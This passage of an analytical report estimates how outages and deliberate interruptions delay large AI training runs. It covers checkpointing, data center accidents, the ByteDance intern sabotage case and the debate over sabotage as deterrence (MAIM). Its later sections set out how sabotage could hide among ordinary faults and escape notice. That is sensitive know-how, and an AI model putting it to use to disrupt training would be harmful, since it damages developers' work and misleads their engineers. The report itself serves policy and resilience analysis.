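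It also assumes that a replacement is always available. If the spares run out, the job has to wait for a repair, which takes 24 hours on average in the model by Quirk and colleagues. In the worked example, the job on 16,384 GPUs loses about 11 minutes to an ordinary stop, including rework. One 24-hour wait would take as much time as 130 of these stops, which would normally happen over 17 days.

Finally, the rework term holds only if the latest checkpoint is usable. If a fault corrupts the model and engineers notice it only after a time E, the average rework is E + T/2. According to the 2013 paper, this delay adds the same amount of rework whatever the interval, so the best interval does not change. Saxena and colleagues conclude instead that the job should save less often, at intervals slightly longer than E. Their conclusion is less convincing because their formula rounds E down to a whole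 number of checkpoint intervals, so it counts no delay when the interval is longer than E.

Saxena and colleagues are right that the operator must keep more than one checkpoint. If corruption goes unnoticed for 42 minutes in the 100,000-GPU example, the job will have saved about 13 checkpoints since the fault, and all of them may be corrupted.

For checkpoints held in memory, Epoch AI calculates the chance of losing every copy by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. For 1,000 GPUs over 60 days, with two copies of everything, its formula gives a loss of every copy in about one in 32,000 training runs. Epoch AI's published figure is one in 533, probably because it confused minutes with seconds. The calculation does not apply to a power cut that shuts down all the machines at once.

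## Accidents that stop a whole data center

The formula for lost time assumes that a working replacement is always available, which is true in most training records. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a 65-billion-parameter model was trained on 480 GPUs. Hardware broke almost every week, and each time the engineers swapped the faulty host for one of four spares and restarted from the latest checkpoint. But spare hosts are usually in the same building as the machines they replace, so a loss of power, cooling or storage in that building can stop both.

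Training records contain almost no accidents that stopped a whole data center. Duan and colleagues name power cuts and cooling failures as causes of instability, but Meta's list of 419 unexpected stops for Llama 3 has no category for a building losing power or cooling. The three "power supply" failures on that list were probably faults in single servers. Lablup's longest recovery took 53 hours and BLOOM's worst outages lasted 5 to 10 hours, but neither operator had lost the whole site. Evidence about longer stops has to come from data centers in general.

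### How often data centers fail

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) is the latest yearly study of outages from the Uptime Institute, which sets reliability standards for data centers. It combines two anonymous surveys with a collection of publicly reported outages. More than 800 operators answered the larger survey in the second quarter of 2025. Half reported an outage at their organization in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Of those, about 10% rated their worst outage as serious or severe, which means it caused at least some financial loss and disruption of service.

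About 5% of operators therefore had a serious or severe outage in three years. At that rate, a 54-day run like the one Meta reported for Llama 3 would have about a 1-in-400 chance of such an outage, and a hundred such runs would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one. The lack of cases in training records is thus weak evidence that AI sites are safe from such accidents.

This estimate is rough. Many operators run several sites, so the rate per site is lower than the rate per operator. But Uptime judges severity largely by the harm to customers and finances, so it might class an outage as minor even if it stopped a training run for hours. The chance of an outage of any severity in 54 days would be about 3%.

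Power problems caused 45% of the operators' most recent significant outages, compared with 54% a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered this question, so chance could explain the drop. The most common source of these problems was the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and electronics that keep servers running until generators start. Transfer switches, which change the power source, and generators came next. In the second survey, which Uptime ran in February and March 2026, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their major outages.

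The duration figures come from the public collection, which lists 122 outages for 2025. Operators resolved 55% of them within 12 hours. The share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row, partly because of damaged fibre-optic cables and cyberattacks. A cut cable outside the building would not necessarily stop a training run that used only one site, so these durations are an imperfect guide to how long training runs would be interrupted.

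Uptime's collection includes only outages that users noticed, so it misses outages at sites that only train models, which have no users. Donnellan and colleagues write that failures at large AI training sites are "not yet well understood".

AI data centers may well fail more often than others. Donnellan and colleagues note that some developers built large training sites quickly, with little backup equipment, although newer sites tend to have more. Training also strains the equipment. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in power demand are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected.

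Counts of the worst accidents are rising too. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026) reports that a public register of energy incidents listed 8 data center fires and power failures worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by mid-October. More data centers and more thorough reporting could explain much of the increase.

### Five accidents

| Accident | Cause | Time to restore service | Data lost |
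|---|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud, Strasbourg, March 2021 | Fire in rooms with batteries and UPS equipment | Weeks for some services | Some customers' data |
| Google, Paris region, April 2023 | Water leak, then a battery-room fire | About 26 hours for most of the region | None |
| South Korean government, Daejeon, September 2025 | Lithium-ion battery fire | 21 days for half the systems, 95 days for all | 858 terabytes |
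| CyrusOne, late 2025 | Mistake during cooling maintenance | 11 hours | Not reported |
| Stargate, Abilene, winter 2025–26 | Winter weather and faults in cooling equipment | Several days | Not reported |

The Strasbourg fire set off an alarm at 00:35 on 10 March 2021, and firefighters put it out at 10:02. It destroyed one building and four of the twelve rooms in the building next door. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official French investigation, estimates that about 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point. The fire started almost simultaneously in batteries and in a UPS unit, but the investigators did not establish why. The site had smoke detectors but no automatic extinguishers.

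*Clearing the smoke when fire strikes*, an article in Data Center Dynamics, places Strasbourg at the extreme end of the range. It compares the weeks of disruption there with an average of 17.5 hours in a group of less destructive incidents.

A cooling pipe in Paris leaked into a UPS room on 25 April 2023 and started a fire, according to Google Cloud (2023). Google had already begun shutting down the cluster nearest the leak when the fire department ordered power cut to the whole building. The region had three buildings with independent power and cooling, so the other two should have kept services running. But Google had mistakenly put two of the three copies of a crucial database in the building that lost power, and services failed across the region.

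Restarting took hours even after the danger had passed. Google restored the database 20 hours after the leak began, but most computing services took another six. Staff had to update access permissions, deal with false error reports from many storage volumes starting at once, and put the region back on the list of active ones, from which they had removed it during the emergency. A training job would face some of these delays before it could restart.

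Smoke damage kept one cluster from ever returning to service. Cleaners took its servers apart, removed the soot and reassembled them so that Google could recover the data. The cleaners didn't start pumping out the standing water until 29 April. A training run whose only checkpoints were in that cluster would have lost none of them, but it couldn't have read them for more than three days.

The Daejeon fire began on 26 September 2025 while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. Officials later raised the total number of affected systems from 647 to 709.

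Recovery was slow even for equipment that the fire had not touched. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"* reports that only 110 systems were working again on 2 October. At least 441 of the 551 systems that staff had shut down as a precaution were therefore still offline more than five days after the fire began. The same newspaper reported that half of the disrupted systems were restored after 21 days (*Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*) and that recovery finished on 30 December (*'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*).

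All three fires stopped far more equipment than they burned. The operator in Strasbourg also shut down utilities across the whole site for safety checks before restarting the undamaged parts. The amount of hardware destroyed is therefore a poor guide to how long an outage lasts.

### The closest case to a stopped training run

There is no known published case of a power, cooling, storage or network failure stopping a large training run for days. A long logbook, such as the 114-page one for OPT-175B, may still contain one. Companies also have little reason to announce such a stop, because it may not affect customers.

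The closest case happened in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs a data center for OpenAI's Stargate project. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling in early 2026 and shut down several buildings for days. *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that two buildings were already running both training jobs and services for users. Some training jobs therefore probably stopped or moved, but information on which jobs were affected and how long they were delayed is not public.

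Accounts of the outage differ. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* describes one outage of several days at a campus that then had only two buildings, so "several buildings" may include some that were not yet in use. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says the site went offline "for days at a time", which suggests more than one outage, and gives both power equipment and cooling as causes. In either account, the site was down for longer than any stop in Meta's or Google's published training figures.

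### What decides the delay

After such an accident, the operator can wait for the site to return or move the run to another one. The delay depends on which option is faster:

wait = outage + restart + rework since the last surviving checkpoint

move = time to free other accelerators + transfer + restart + rework since the last off-site copy

Suppose an accident happens on day 40 of a run. The operator needs 24 hours to free enough accelerators elsewhere and one hour to transfer the checkpoint and restart. If it copies a checkpoint to another site once a day, it must redo 12 hours of training on average, so moving delays the run by 37 hours in total. The table compares this with waiting, leaving out the restart and the small amount of rework when the local checkpoints survive.

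| Accident | Delay if the run waits | Delay if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11-hour outage, as at CyrusOne | 11 hours | 37 hours |
| 26-hour outage, as in most of the Paris region | 26 hours | 37 hours |
| 21-day outage, off-site copy exists | 21 days | 37 hours |
| 21-day outage, every checkpoint destroyed | 61 days | 41 days |

Moving the run to another data center makes little sense in a short outage but can save weeks in a long one. Losing every checkpoint delays the run more than losing the building for three weeks, because all 40 days of work have to be repeated. The same would be true if the damage were deliberate.

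Keeping a checkpoint at another site is fairly easy. Beam's full checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in about 10 minutes. The South Korean government lost more than a hundred times as much data from a shared drive for officials. BEST Magazine reports that the drive was the only one of the 96 destroyed systems without a backup, and a ministry official described it as large-capacity, low-performance storage.

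An operator might have time to send a last copy after the first alarm, but a sudden power failure would give no warning. In Paris, Google's engineers learned of the leak about an hour before they began a controlled shutdown. In Strasbourg, the operator had at most 38 minutes, because backup power to the burning building went off at 01:13, according to DCD's *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*.

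Some teams have stored checkpoints remotely for other reasons. *Compass* (2024), which presents a language model for South-east Asia, describes sending each 100-gigabyte checkpoint to a remote repository and deleting the local copy to keep the disks from filling up. This would protect the run from a fire if the repository was in another building. Copies held only in the hosts' memory would not protect it.

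Finding other accelerators is harder, especially for the largest runs. A job on 480 GPUs could fit into a small part of many clusters, but one on 100,000 would need most of another very large site. A company that owns such a site would probably have to stop research there or take chips from user services. On shared machines, even an ordinary restart can be delayed. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that once other users had joined the cluster, each new job had to queue until enough hosts were free.

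An outage at a provider of rented computing capacity may affect several companies at once. In early September 2026, SpaceXAI apologised for an outage that affected its Grok chatbot and its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). A company that relies on one provider for both its main and reserve accelerators could lose them together.

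An outage delays a run less if the software can keep training on the remaining accelerators. A run that continues at half speed during a 10-day outage loses five days instead of ten. BLOOM could not have done this, because it needed all 48 of its hosts. Meta's system, with its replicas spread evenly over four buildings, could lose one building and continue at three-quarters of its normal speed. A 10-day outage would then delay the run by about two and a half days, as long as the remaining buildings didn't share a power supply with the failed building or depend on a database in it.

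## How many extra interruptions a given delay would take

To estimate how many extra stops would delay a run by a given time, divide that time by the average loss per stop. A week is 10,080 minutes. Llama 3 lost at most about 17 minutes per stop, so if deliberate stops cost no more than ordinary ones:

10,080 minutes ÷ 17 minutes per stop = about 590 extra stops

Meta recorded 419 unexpected stops in 54 days of that run. Another 590 over the same period would raise the daily average from about 8 to about 19. A 30-day delay would take about 2,500 extra stops. The true numbers of extra stops are probably higher, because 17 minutes is an upper limit on the time lost per stop.

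The table repeats the calculation for other runs. The last column shows how long each run took to lose a week to ordinary interruptions.

| Run | Minutes lost per stop | Extra stops for a week's delay | Ordinary stops per day | Days for ordinary stops to cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.7–2 | 5,000–15,000 | 48–143 | about 106 |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 5–8 | 1,300–2,000 | 9 | 140–230 |
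| Llama 3 | up to 17 | at least 590 | 9 | at least 70 |
| Beam | 47 | about 210 | 5 | 42 |
| Solar Open | 180–240 | 40–60 | 0.4 | 100–130 |

Upstage's training run for Solar Open, on 480 GPUs, stopped least often of the five runs, but each extra stop would have delayed it most. The number of extra stops needed to cause a given delay depends mainly on how quickly the operator recovers from each one.

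An extra 590 stops would be less conspicuous on a larger job. The synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs described earlier stops every half hour, or about 2,600 times in 54 days. With the 10-minute restart that Meta measured, each stop loses nearly 13 minutes, so a week's delay would take about 800 extra stops and raise the total by only about 30%. With Meta's replica system, which loses 3.6 to 5 minutes per failure, the same delay would take 2,000 to 2,800 extra stops and roughly double the total.

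### One long stop instead of many short ones

A single stop must last almost 168 hours to delay a run by a week, because restarting and redoing lost work normally add only minutes. Few ordinary events last that long. A week's delay would take about 15 outages as long as CyrusOne's (11 hours), six or seven as long as Google's in Paris (26 hours), or three or four recoveries as long as Lablup's longest (53 hours). Of the data center accidents described above, only the fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon stopped some services for weeks.

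If the run can continue on part of its hardware, an outage has to last longer to cause the same delay. With one of its four buildings out of service, Meta's replica system would fall a week behind after 28 days and a month behind after 120 days.

An operator that can move the run to another site can limit the delay further. In the earlier example, moving delayed the run by 37 hours, however long the first site stayed closed. A week's delay would then occur only if the operator had no free accelerators elsewhere or no recent copy of the model.

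A run can also lose a week without stopping at all, if silent data corruption goes unnoticed for seven days.

### When a run would absorb small disruptions

Minor sabotage may cause little delay because recovery from interruptions has become routine. Large runs stop several times a day, software restarts them, and frequent checkpoints limit how much work has to be repeated. Some projects, like BLOOM, also have spare time in their schedules. A deliberate stop that resembles an ordinary one adds only a few minutes, but sabotage might differ from ordinary faults in several ways.

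An attacker who chooses when to cause a fault can delay the run only modestly more than a random fault would. A random fault loses half a checkpoint interval of work on average, and a deliberately timed one loses at most a whole interval. In the worked example on 16,384 GPUs, the worst timing raises the loss from 11 minutes to 15.

The kind of fault matters much more. The average stop is short because most ordinary faults are easy to locate, but the numerical errors in Meta's 32,000-GPU job took hours to days to trace. If each deliberate stop lasted 10 hours, 17 would cause a week's delay, compared with 590 stops of Llama 3's average length. Operators can reduce this risk. Meta's job evidently kept training during much of the search, and ByteDance's SDCHunter cut diagnosis from days to less than two hours. An attacker who relied on one kind of hard-to-find fault could lose the advantage once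 engineers had solved the first few cases.

Operators also choose how many spares to keep based on the usual failure rate. When the spares run out, the job waits for a repair. Quirk and colleagues assume that a repair takes 24 hours on average, so seven such waits in a row would delay the run by a week. But a large company can take machines from other work instead of waiting, and a stop that doesn't damage hardware uses up no spares.

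Extra interruptions could also take up engineers' time. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly in three of Llama 3's 466 interruptions. At that rate, 590 more interruptions would require about four interventions, which any large team could manage. Engineers would have to intervene far more often if the software could not diagnose the extra interruptions. Lablup's long recoveries at night and on weekends suggest how much time a small team could lose.

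The estimate of a few minutes per stop also assumes that the latest checkpoint is undamaged. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that developers would lose only limited progress if someone sabotaged a model's training, because they track the model's performance closely and can return to an earlier version. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.) He allows that they might not notice the damage immediately.

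The evidence on silent data corruption supports only part of this argument. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of faults. Older checkpoints limit the damage, but only if they go back far enough. BLOOM's 15 to 20 most recent copies covered about two to two and a half days of training. Keeping a few older copies requires far fewer resources than repeating the work, so an operator that expects sabotage can largely solve this problem, although early detection is harder.

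Finally, an operator that suspects sabotage may itself stop the run to inspect its machines, change its passwords or check its code. A week's pause would delay the run as much as 590 ordinary stops, even if the original disruption lasted minutes. None of the run reports mentions such a pause, so its likely length is unknown. The operator could shorten it by inspecting suspect machines separately while the others continue, as ByteDance does with faulty GPUs, but that works less well if the engineers don't know which machines to suspect.

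### Sabotage that looks like ordinary faults

So far, this report has used ordinary faults to estimate how much delay extra interruptions would add. An operator also has to notice sabotage among these faults. A small loss may matter little to the total delay and still be hard to detect.

The Llama 3 training run gives a rough idea of how much delay from sabotage could go unnoticed. If its 419 unexpected stops over almost two months were independent, chance alone could plausibly have made the total 40 higher or lower. Forty extra stops at 17 minutes each would delay the run by about 11 hours, so sabotage that caused a delay of that size would not be detectable from the total.

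Failure rates vary much more than chance predicts, so the hidden loss could be larger. On Meta's larger research cluster, the 30-day failure rate peaked at about 2.7 times its overall average. In a month like that, Llama 3's training would have stopped about 390 more times than usual, which would have delayed it by up to 4.7 days. One of the two long ByteDance runs on 9,600 GPUs also had unplanned incidents almost twice as often as the other, for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

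For the synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs, even a week's delay could fall within this range, because it would take only about 30% more stops than usual. The operator of a new cluster may not know the usual rate, since published figures for a job of that size imply anything from 18 to 50 minutes between failures.

However, engineers may investigate the number of interruptions even when it has an innocent explanation. Meta's engineers investigated the wave of failures in late 2023 and traced it to a GPU driver. Operators also look at which hosts fail and how, so a few similar failures may prompt a search even if the total is normal. Extra stops are therefore easiest to overlook when they cause little delay. As stops accumulate, engineers become more likely to look for a common cause, though they may spend a long time looking for a bug rather than sabotage.

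### The ByteDance intern case

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The intern had worked on the company's advertising technology team.

According to the South China Morning Post, social media posts claimed that the intern had disrupted training on over 8,000 H100s and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance rejected reports of more than $10 million in damage and said that its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected.

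ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). The company alleged that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that the court also ordered him to forfeit his wages, according to another ifeng article (凤凰网科技, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*, 2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to his three years' wages plus some of the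 company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

The ruling, as reported, does not establish how much training time the team lost. The accounts of how long the interference went on differ widely:

| Account | Duration | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Tian | about ten days | about five stops to another intern's program |
| ByteDance | June and July 2024 | one research project |
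| Former colleagues | March to 30 July 2024 | an image-generation project, then a video-generation project |

Tian admits interfering but says he was responding to the other intern's habit of stopping colleagues' programs. If his account is right, the direct loss was small. Even if each stop wasted three to four hours, as with Solar Open, five stops would waste less than a day.

The colleagues describe something much more disruptive. They allege that the interference was made to look like random faults, and that staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle searched for the cause until a breakthrough on 30 July, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that they found the altered code by chance. Until then, they had repeatedly reread logs, rerun jobs and tried to reproduce the problem on different machines. Because the faults came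 and went, a successful run after a change didn't prove they had fixed the problem.

Three people signed the colleagues' account, and 凤凰网科技 found that two of them are joint first authors on the video project. They therefore probably had direct knowledge of the problems, but their account is only one side of a dispute. It also conflicts with ByteDance's statements about which work was affected, since the colleagues describe the video project as strategically important.

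Neither side has published the number of GPU-hours or days lost. The first project used no more than 100 GPUs, so readers can learn little about it from the rumoured figure of 8,000. If the colleagues are right, most of the loss came from months of diagnosis, which an estimate based on the average restart would leave out. An intern with access to the team's systems also poses a different threat from a foreign government, which might have to gain that access first but could draw on much greater resources.

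### The dispute over sabotage as deterrence

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival's project as a threat to its survival would sabotage it, first covertly and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks. Because each side would expect this, neither would try to gain a decisive lead.

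Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are vulnerable because their data centers are large and hard to hide and most laboratories have lax security. They also claim that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. That would likely cause a far longer disruption than any number of restarts, and it would mostly affect future clusters.

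Their critics doubt that sabotage would delay a determined rival for long. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move training elsewhere. Abecassis concludes that sabotage "only likely delays, not denies". In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is limited. The result also depends on how quickly the organizers assume a project recovers.

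Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, raise a different objection. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that the threat may not deter a state, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of these researchers, says the threat isn't credible without nuclear weapons.

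Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. Minor sabotage would warn the rival that worse could follow, and the rival would have to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. A count of minutes lost per stop does not include that money and effort. A project could recover from every incident within minutes and still move more slowly because of the security it had added.

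The warning only works, though, if the rival recognises it as one, so the ability to hide among ordinary faults is a disadvantage here. Hendrycks and Khoja write that deterrence does not require the victim to know who was responsible. But a victim that blames the disruption on a bad network card doesn't know that anyone was responsible, and has no reason to change course.

None of these essays uses data on how often training runs fail or how quickly they recover. The figures above support the critics on small disruptions, since a modern run would need hundreds or thousands of average stops to fall a week behind. They are less informative about the larger attacks central to the proposal. The critics' examples of rebuilding and moving also lack durations. Moving a run might delay it by a day or two if another site is ready, while rebuilding a large data center would take far longer.

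Abecassis cites one figure for physical damage, from the Stuxnet computer worm, which he says probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. He infers that a similar attack on AI hardware would only slow a project down. This is correct for a run that can continue on the remaining 89% of its GPUs, which would take about nine weeks to fall a week behind. A run like BLOOM, which needed all 48 of its hosts, would stop unless it had enough spares.

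The importance of a week's delay depends on the pace of the AI race. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI when they wrote, and a week is about 4% of that lead. At Llama 3's 17 minutes per stop, closing the whole gap would take more than 15,000 extra stops, or 42 a day for a year. Abecassis raises the possibility that AI systems that design their own successors could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, in which case a week would matter much more. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that process to take months to years, which would give rivals more time to act but make each week of delay less valuable.

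To save computing time, Google and Meta developed systems that continue training after a failure, and these systems also reduce the effect of minor sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

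Karl Mueller, one of Rehman's co-authors at RAND, sees resilience as part of the solution. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt so that a rival has less reason to attack it. Operators of large clusters are already making them more resilient for commercial reasons.
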